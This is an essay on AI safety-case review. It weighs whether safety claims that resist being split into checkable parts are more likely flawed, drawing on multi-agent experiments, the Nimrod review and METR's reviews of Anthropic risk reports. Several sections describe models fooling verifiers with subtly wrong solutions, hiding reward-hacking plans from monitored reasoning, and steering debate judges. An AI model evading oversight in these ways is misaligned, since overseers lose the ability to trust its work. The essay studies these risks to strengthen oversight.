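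When Petiot and colleagues' tool finds a possible counterexample, it runs the real code on the same input to see whether the failure occurs. A safety reviewer often has no way to do this. A past accident can sometimes serve as the check, as the CrowdStrike failure did for the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case. Reviewers can also test some parts of a safety case directly, such as RobotCorp's code oversight. But no comparable test shows how an agent will behave once it is deployed and has a real opportunity to cause harm.

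Without such a test, a reviewer can't safely conclude by elimination that the checker is at fault. Reviewers could still use the rewording test by giving several people the same subclaim in different words. If their verdicts vary, at least some of the failures come from the reviewers or the wording.

However, a single success counts for much less in safety review than in proving statements. Once a solver proves a statement in one wording out of 100, the 99 failures don't matter, but a safety claim that only one reviewer in 100 accepts is still in serious doubt. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 3% chance of approving a false claim. A developer who could keep rewording the claim for new reviewers would have a 95% chance of at least one approval in 100 attempts.

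For many safety claims that resist splitting, the cause will therefore remain unknown. Petiot and colleagues suggest testing a smaller range of inputs when their tool returns "unknown". An overseer could similarly restrict an AI agent to a few tasks and permissions, so that it has fewer ways to cause harm and reviewers can examine each one. That might justify the restricted use, but the claim about wider use would still be unresolved.

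## Whether the difficulty lies in the task or in the planner

A program proof may fail because of the code, a weak contract or the prover. When people or AI agents split other kinds of work, the fault may also lie with whoever planned the split. An overseer can investigate by giving the same task to a different planner. An early experiment by Ought illustrates how little we can learn about a task from dividing it only one way.

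### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers work on problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed a code editor and a document of notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and programming. Each would have taken one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

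At the solo rate, 48 hours would have been enough for at least 32 problems. But the comparison is unfair to the relay, because its players divided their time among 40 problems. Fifteen of those had five players or fewer, so they got at most 50 minutes each.

The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress but never reached the answer. One line of their program wrongly recorded the first digit of each number as missing, and the bug was still there when the last player took over. A player had to understand both the problem and the code to find it, and ten minutes was too short for that. Someone with an uninterrupted hour would probably have found it.

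Another player recalled turns that began with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, so reading took up most of the time. Progress was best when an earlier player had left a job that needed no knowledge of the rest of the work, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On one problem, the players built on each other's work so well that they had the answer after three turns.

Wentworth counts the relay as evidence that people are bad at dividing up thinking, but the organisers were more cautious. Their players were new to this way of working and might have improved with practice. The organisers also couldn't tell how much of the trouble came from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software. One person working alone can solve each of the problems, so all 36 failures were false alarms, if we count the unfinished chains as failures.

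### What goes wrong when an AI agent plans the split

In many teams of AI agents, a planner splits the goal into subtasks, gives each to a worker agent with a short brief, and merges the answers. Suppose someone asks such a team whether a company can repay its debts. The planner might assign revenue to one worker and costs to another. If it assigns no one to check when the loans fall due, the report may be wrong even though both workers did their jobs. A worker may also lack context, such as that the client cares only about the European business. Subtasks can also depend on each other in ways the planner missed. If one worker converts currencies at today's rate and the other at last year's average, subtracting costs from revenue gives a meaningless figure. The mistake will probably reach the client unless someone checks the merged report.

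*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) catalogues failures like these in seven agent frameworks. Its final collection has 1,642 records of agents at work, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The paper sorts the failures into 14 kinds in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. For example, agents disobeyed the task specification, failed to ask for clarification, ignored what another agent had told them, or repeated finished steps. "Misalignment" here means that agents work at cross purposes, even if none has a harmful aim.

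Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair one of the frameworks, ChatDev, in which agents play the roles in a small software company. One redesign raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points and another by 15.6. The model and the user's request stayed the same, so the failures these redesigns fixed came from how the team was organised. The models they studied, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, are long out of date.

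A 2026 successor, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, covers agents that each hold private information and may work for different people. Some failures are the same as before, such as "delegation without integration", where an agent hands out a subtask but doesn't use the result. Others get worse, such as when a task's scope is distorted as one agent passes it to another. New failures also arise because an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs.

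### Tasks that gain from division and tasks that lose

A catalogue of failures doesn't show whether one agent would have done better alone. To make that comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a single agent and four kinds of team on four sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, agents worked separately and a program merged their answers. In the second, a planner directed workers. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a planner with some direct contact between workers.

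| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks with software tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Planning how to craft items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Every kind of team did much better than one agent at financial analysis and much worse at Minecraft planning. The two tasks need about the same number of steps, so length doesn't explain the difference. Agents can study revenue, costs and competitors separately, but each action in Minecraft uses up materials and changes what the next action can do, so an agent can't plan sensibly without knowing the current inventory.

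Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same budget of reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without this control, a team might do better only because it used more computation. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study in which single agents matched or beat several kinds of team with the same budget on questions that require combining facts.

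In one study, adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. The study has since grown to 260 configurations and six benchmarks, and *AgentRadio* (2026) reports the same threshold for the larger version. The threshold is a rough guide at best. In the original version, a formula based on the task, the model and the team explained 51% of the variation in held-out results. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a figure of 37%.

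### A million easy moves and 195 harder ones

Splitting a task into very small pieces can work very well when people supply the right split. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single mistake ruins the attempt.

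Each call to the model covered one move. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system kept querying the model until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the model gets each move wrong with probability 1 in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it has practically no chance of finishing the task correctly without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises that chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

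Before counting votes, the system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, its answers tend to be long and badly formatted. Around 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 1 in 1,000 shorter ones. Excessive length therefore had a likelihood ratio of around 100, far higher than any ratio for failed splits in Ought's film-review experiment. About 90% of the long answers were still right, but discarding them didn't matter because asking again took few resources. The rule helped mainly by removing cases where the model made the same mistake twice in a row, which voting handles badly.

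The model did none of the planning in this experiment; people chose the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Meyerson and colleagues call the automatic discovery of good splits an open question.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that almost the same method fails on a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping them along a line. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini, given the correct strategy and making one move per call, never solved this version, and voting did not help.

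Most of the moves were easy for the model, but it got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Voting makes such errors more common. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes. The right answer then wins only 23% of the time. If the required lead is ten votes, it wins less than 2% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé then added lookahead. If several independent predictions of the next move agree, their program accepts the move. If they disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the program chooses the current move by a vote among these plans. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can detect by planning ahead. With this change, o4-mini solved the 195-move puzzle 76% of the time.

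### Changing the planner while keeping the task

The Checkers Jumping results suggest a test for any task that resists splitting. The overseer keeps the task, the standard of success and the total computing budget fixed, and changes three other things:

- the planner, and if possible the workers
- how much context each worker sees
- the proposed split

If the resistance disappears, it came from the original planner or its arrangements. If it persists through all these changes, that is better evidence that the task itself is hard to split.

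For the 195-move puzzle, the test looks like this:

| Arrangement | What changed | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, one move per call | Starting point | 0% |
| The same, with voting | More attempts at each move | 0% |
| o4-mini, looking ahead when predictions disagree | The split and the context | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, looking ahead in the same way | The model | 100% |

The third row shows that the puzzle can be decomposed. An overseer who stopped after the second row would have seen every attempt fail, and more attempts would only have added to the apparent evidence that it can't be. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so changing the model alone might have removed part of the resistance.

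Because the lookahead changed both the split and the context, we can't tell which mattered more. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, separated the two by comparing a single agent with two arrangements that used the same list of subtasks. Each worker saw everything that had happened before in the first arrangement, but only a short message from the previous worker in the second. Since the split was identical, any difference between these arrangements had to come from the lost context. Short messages helped when they kept nearly everything the next worker needed, because they also removed clutter. When they left out something important, they helped less or made the results worse.

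Whether a split looks successful can depend on how often handovers lose essential information. Anchan and Sen give the example of agents reconciling a ledger one transaction at a time. Under their illustrative error rates, a single agent, which makes more errors as its context fills up, would get through 20 transactions without a mistake 57% of the time. Four agents handling five transactions each would succeed 71% of the time if each handover had a 2% chance of losing something essential. At a 10% chance, they would succeed only 55% of the time, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the ledger resists splitting.

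In a real test on one model, Anchan and Sen measured the two effects separately and predicted that splitting would start to help on ledgers of about 10 transactions. It did help at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and the team's success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test anything shorter, so the predicted turning point is unconfirmed.

The planner can make an even larger difference. Anchan and Sen cite work by Jwalapuram and colleagues, who tested six automated frameworks on a task with a lot of context. The frameworks failed, but a split designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. A developer who had tried only the six frameworks would have had misleading evidence that the task resists decomposition.

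### What persistent resistance is worth

Suppose an overseer thinks a failure is equally likely to come from the planner or the task, and that if the planner is at fault, a new planner would succeed 60% of the time. If three new planners also fail, and their failures are independent, the chance that the task is responsible rises from 50% to 94%. If the three are copies of one model that always succeed or fail together, it rises to only 71%. The overseer should therefore choose planners from different developers, and preferably include a human expert. Relying on the planning of the agent under review would be especially unwise.

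A task can resist every planner and still be sound. The Minecraft tasks resisted four kinds of team across three families of models, although nothing is wrong with the recipes themselves. The test was also incomplete, because the budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt and Kim and colleagues didn't tailor the prompts to each model. They think the agents used most of their tokens keeping track of materials and had too few left to coordinate. Some of the resistance might disappear with a larger budget.

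The test should still make resistance a better warning, because it removes false alarms. In the invented example of 100 submissions, 8 of the 10 flawed ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones resisted splitting. Suppose new planners find a split for 2 of those 8 flawed submissions and 18 of those 27 sound ones. Then 6 flawed and 9 sound submissions still resist, the likelihood ratio rises from 2.7 to 6, and the share of resisters that are flawed rises from 23% to 40%. But 4 flawed submissions now split cleanly instead of 2, so the overseer will miss twice as many unless the new splits expose their flaws.

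Mistaking a bad split for a good one is a bigger worry in a safety assessment than in a puzzle. Anyone can check whether the pieces in Checkers Jumping ended up in the right places, so a split that works is easy to recognise. A planner given ten alignment papers could make the task look easy to split by ignoring the assumptions the papers share. The overseer might then think that an earlier planner that failed to split the task was incompetent, when it was actually more careful. Before deciding that the task can be split after all, the overseer has to check that the new plan has a justified way of recombining the results.

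Newer models may also change how much resistance to expect. Yu and colleagues found that stronger models gained less from short messages and lost more when the messages left something out. Attempts to divide work among strong agents may therefore fail more often on sound tasks, because one agent can manage alone. But OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so very large teams can succeed on extremely hard work, at least where software can check the final proof. All the controlled comparisons above used models well behind the best of late 2026, so their exact thresholds may already be out of date.

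### Failing at a task and concealing harm

These experiments measure whether agents complete a task correctly. An agent that produced a correct financial report and secretly sent the client's data to someone else would count as a success in all of them, while one that honestly lost track of its Minecraft materials would count as a failure.

Google's summary of its own study blurs this distinction. Under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature", *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reports that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a planner. The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret because the original paper defines it as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, but separate agents failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of only 1.2. Whatever it measures, it concerns mistakes by agents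 that were trying to do the job. A planner that catches arithmetic errors may not catch a worker that hides what it is doing, and the planner may itself be hiding something.

The methods that worked on Towers of Hanoi have the same limitation. Voting removes errors that differ from one call to the next. If a model had a hidden reason to choose a particular wrong move, every copy would have the same reason and together they would outvote the right answer, much as o4-mini's consistent mistakes did. The rule for discarding suspect answers wouldn't help much either, because it relies on signs of confusion, and a model that chose the wrong move deliberately could give a short answer in the correct format.

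To estimate a likelihood ratio for concealed harm, researchers would have to plant hidden harm in some tasks, leave otherwise similar tasks clean, and count how often each kind resisted splitting under several planners. None of the studies of agent teams described here did this.

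## What happens when failure to split carries a penalty

A developer that can't release a model until its safety case splits into checkable parts has a strong reason to produce such a split. An AI agent has a similar reason if its training reward depends on one. Whether resistance to decomposition remains a useful warning depends on whether the penalty changes the work of authors with sound claims more than the work of authors with flawed ones.

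The table starts with the invented example of 100 submissions and adds two ways in which a penalty might change its numbers, also invented.

| | Flawed that resist (of 10) | Sound that resist (of 90) | Likelihood ratio | Flawed share of those that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8 | 27 | 2.7 | 3% |
| Mostly sound work gets new splits | 7 | 9 | 7 | 4% |
| Mostly flawed work gets new splits | 2 | 18 | 1 | 10% |

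Resistance to decomposition becomes a better warning sign if the penalty mainly makes honest authors take more care, but a worthless one if it mainly leads people to disguise flaws. In the second case, a submission that splits cleanly is as likely to be flawed as one picked at random. An overseer still using figures from before the penalty would put that chance at 3% when it was really 10%.

### Training models to be easy to check

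In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a language model has to satisfy a checker. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for right answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

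Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover wrote new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that did.

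Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and contractors judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the starting model's solutions and were correct much more often. But they were correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax", and a developer under competitive pressure may be unwilling to accept it.

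The sneaky solutions improved too. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had subtler flaws, such as an equation that didn't match the words of the problem. When GPT-4 scored short portions of these solutions, the average score rose from round to round, but the lowest score in each solution stayed very low. The model had learned to write wrong solutions in which most parts were fine. Averaging the scores would have increasingly misled an overseer, who could still have found the flaw by looking at the worst part. The contractors also got worse at judging these solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Since Kirchner and colleagues deliberately rewarded deception in this role, the experiment doesn't show that a model rewarded only for clear, correct work would start to deceive.

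It does show that a prover can learn to fool a fixed checker. Within each round, the sneaky solutions eventually became as convincing to the verifier as correct ones had been, and deception became harder again only with a newly trained verifier. Larger verifiers resisted deception for longer. No attack succeeded after the initial round within the 8,000 training steps allowed when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, but some kept succeeding until the fourth round when it had a thousandth. However, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes.

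An overseer who penalises failed splits should therefore keep measuring the likelihood ratio with newly planted flaws. This is much harder for safety assessments than for the maths problems used by Kirchner and colleagues, who knew all the right answers and used them in training. Kenton and colleagues later delayed this kind of gaming through debate training with a judge that had no access to the answers, but they still needed the answers to see that the training had worked.

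### Clear steps that are not the real reasons

A model can produce a solution that is easy to check without revealing how it found the solution. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility without considering the prover's own reasoning. They suggest that a model could even reason in one text and write a proof for the reader in another. Separating the two is harmless in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found.

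This matters more when the overseer wants to know what an agent is trying to do. Suppose an agent recommends a software supplier because the supplier's product would give the agent more access to the company's systems. It could support the recommendation with five true statements about price, reliability and customer service. Each would pass a check, and the overseer would learn that the supplier is a reasonable choice, but not why the agent chose it.

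Rewarding reasoning that looks good can make this worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, often included its plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised such statements heavily, the model learned to leave them out and kept cheating.

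This kind of pressure also occurs outside experiments. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, that the company exposed chain-of-thought reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". That makes an innocent-looking chain of thought weaker evidence that Anthropic's models concealed nothing, though it doesn't show that they concealed anything.

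### True statements that steer the judge

An agent that makes only accurate statements and defends a correct conclusion can still have another aim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who correctly argues that it is unsafe also wants people to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, and picks evidence that points that way. The judge reaches the right verdict but may leave with a belief about the cause that nobody examined.

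The problem can be analysed mathematically in doubly-efficient debate, applied to a long computation that includes chance events. At each step, one debater, Alice, reports the probability of the next result. If her opponent, Bob, challenges a report, the judge tests it by sampling. Alice has to estimate her probabilities from samples, so the judge must tolerate small errors. She can exploit that tolerance by shifting every estimate slightly up to convey one message, or slightly down to convey the opposite.

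In the least sensitive computation their theorem covers, Alice can shift each probability by almost 1/2,400 with hardly any effect on her chance of winning. The information she conveys grows in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, so she would need roughly six million steps to reveal much about a single yes-or-no question. Written arguments have far fewer steps, but the bridge example suggests that they leave her much more freedom at each one. Holland and colleagues measure only how much information the debate reveals, so it is still unclear how far such choices would sway a human judge.

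Their partial remedy is to let Bob challenge Alice's average error over a window of many recent steps. Chance errors tend to cancel out in the average, while a constant shift doesn't. Their theorem requires a window of more than 256 steps to catch shifts small enough to escape the original check. With 10,000 steps, Alice would almost always lose if she shifted every estimate by 1/15,000 or more. Checking a longer window takes the judge more work, and smaller shifts could still get through.

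A penalty for failed splits doesn't address this problem, because the agent can choose among all the splits that would pass. An overseer can reduce that freedom by choosing the subclaims before seeing the agent's argument, or by having someone else choose them.

### Safety cases written to reassure

Organisations have faced similar incentives for decades. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaping fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct. BAE Systems, which made the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for it between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave thought a competent one would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

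He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. The records therefore showed that the safety case had failed to split into checked parts. This warning didn't help, because BAE Systems did not disclose how much was unfinished and the customer approved the work without finding out.

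Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with shorter, clearer "risk cases" written by people who knew the aircraft. He also warned that notations such as Claims-Arguments-Evidence can tempt authors to assume a system is safe and then look for support. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

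Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for frontier AI could become "paper safety", meaning documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They consider the tests behind these cases rigorous, but object that work on a case usually begins after developers have built the model, and that the case for its safety is that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test engines against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because they made careful decisions throughout its design.

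Under this proposal, developers would start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. They would identify hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the rest, and record each step. For example, a model may learn about biological weapons from its training data, and developers can't remove all the relevant material. They could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add safeguards for requests that still get through. A named risk owner would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

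Starting early could also make gaming harder. If developers recorded every attempt to split a claim, reviewers could see the failed attempts as well as the version that passed. But the Nimrod's open hazards were also on record, so such a log helps only if someone who can withhold approval reads it. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their method with a sample safety argument but do not test whether the method catches more flaws.

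### When to hold a claim up

Resistance to splitting is useful only if it can change what the overseer does. Suppose that accepting a flawed claim causes a loss of L, and that delaying any claim, sound or flawed, causes a loss of C. If the probability of a flaw is p, the expected loss from accepting the claim is p × L. The overseer should delay the claim if p × L is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L.

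At the rates in Ought's film-review experiment, a failed split raises a 5% chance of a flaw to about 8%, and a clean split lowers it to about 0.5%. If accepting a flawed claim costs $100 million, the best decisions are:

| Cost of holding up a claim | C/L | Before splitting (5%) | After a failed split (8%) | After a clean split (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
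| $6 million | 6% | Accept | Hold up | Accept |
| $2 million | 2% | Hold up | Hold up | Accept |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | Hold up | Hold up | Hold up |

The failed split changes the decision only in the second row, where C/L is between 5% and 8%. The clean split changes it in the third row, and would for any C/L between 0.5% and 5%. When a mistake would do far more harm than a delay, the overseer would delay most claims anyway, so splitting is useful mainly for clearing them. Gaming is especially harmful in these cases because it makes clean splits less trustworthy. In the last row, neither result changes the decision, and the overseer needs much stronger evidence.

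Gaming can also make the warning worse than useless. In the second row, accepting every claim would cost an average of $5 million per claim. Holding up only the claims that failed would cost $3.8 million per claim at the pass rates in Ought's data, which were 4% for flawed claims and 42% for sound ones. If gaming raised the pass rate for flawed claims to 40%, the same policy would cost $5.5 million per claim, more than accepting every claim.

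These calculations assume that putting a claim on hold prevents the whole loss, which is true only if the overseer then finds the flaw or keeps the claim on hold. They also use rates from film reviews, and the rates for safety claims may be very different.

### Alternatives to refusing

An overseer who delays a claim can ask the author for another split. This takes little effort, but it gives flawed claims another chance to pass. If attempts were independent and had the same pass rates as in Ought's experiment, about a third of flawed claims would pass at least once in ten attempts. Nearly all sound claims would pass too, so the overseer would raise far fewer false alarms. But 1.7% of the claims that passed would be flawed, compared with 0.5% after a single attempt. The overseer should count the attempts and ask what changed between them.

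Using a second splitter takes more work but is usually better when the stakes are high, because the author can no longer choose which true statements the judge sees. As with changing the planner, it may also show that the first splitter caused the failure.

Narrowing the permitted use reduces the possible loss. If a claim has an 8% chance of being flawed, accepting it in the second row of the table costs $8 million on average, and delaying acceptance costs $6 million. Suppose restrictions would cut the largest possible loss to $20 million, at a cost of $2 million in lost usefulness. The expected total would then be $3.6 million. But the restrictions have to work even if the claim is false. If the claim is that an agent is not scheming, they have to be restrictions that a scheming agent could not evade.

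The overseer can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the split. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 using outside research and its own estimates of how long a task the model could complete, as well as material from Anthropic. A test result that is ten times as likely when a claim is sound as when it is flawed lowers an 8% chance of a flaw to under 1%.

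Outright refusal makes sense when the loss could be enormous or irreversible and nothing else reduces the risk enough. It also causes many false alarms, since 92 of every 100 claims refused at an 8% chance of a flaw would be sound.

### How reviewers treat unfinished arguments now

In its recent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR mostly avoids simply accepting or rejecting them. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the company's eight-claim argument about misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. So they judged the conclusion separately from the argument, and did not treat the argument's weakness as a sign of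 danger.

Their reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve. It also depends on developers knowing what their models can do, and the first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". In Anthropic's report, its own model Claude reviews the risk assessment, but Claude may share blind spots with the models being assessed.

Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact their review, but it had left some examples out of the public version of its own report. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even when a company withholds such details for legitimate reasons, its public argument can look stronger than the full one.

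Confidentiality can also make a sound argument impossible for outsiders to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. A reader's failure to split METR's conclusion into checkable parts is therefore weak evidence about whether it is true. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

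Reviewers sometimes also ask for a better argument. Anthropic's February 2026 report said its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this. METR later published the original review with an updated one that anticipated changes to the public report. METR (2026) included a description of how the two reviews differed and promised another if further changes affected its opinion. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what the first argument lacked, which they couldn't learn from the final argument alone.

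OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It keeps models in isolated computing environments during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff begin to use them. This is close to what Feakins and colleagues recommend, because reviewers can raise problems well before release. They can also keep a model at an earlier stage without rejecting it altogether. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in moving its models forward, so its staff have a reason to write safety cases that pass. A public record of how often reviewers hold a model back, and why, would help outsiders judge whether the reviews have any effect.
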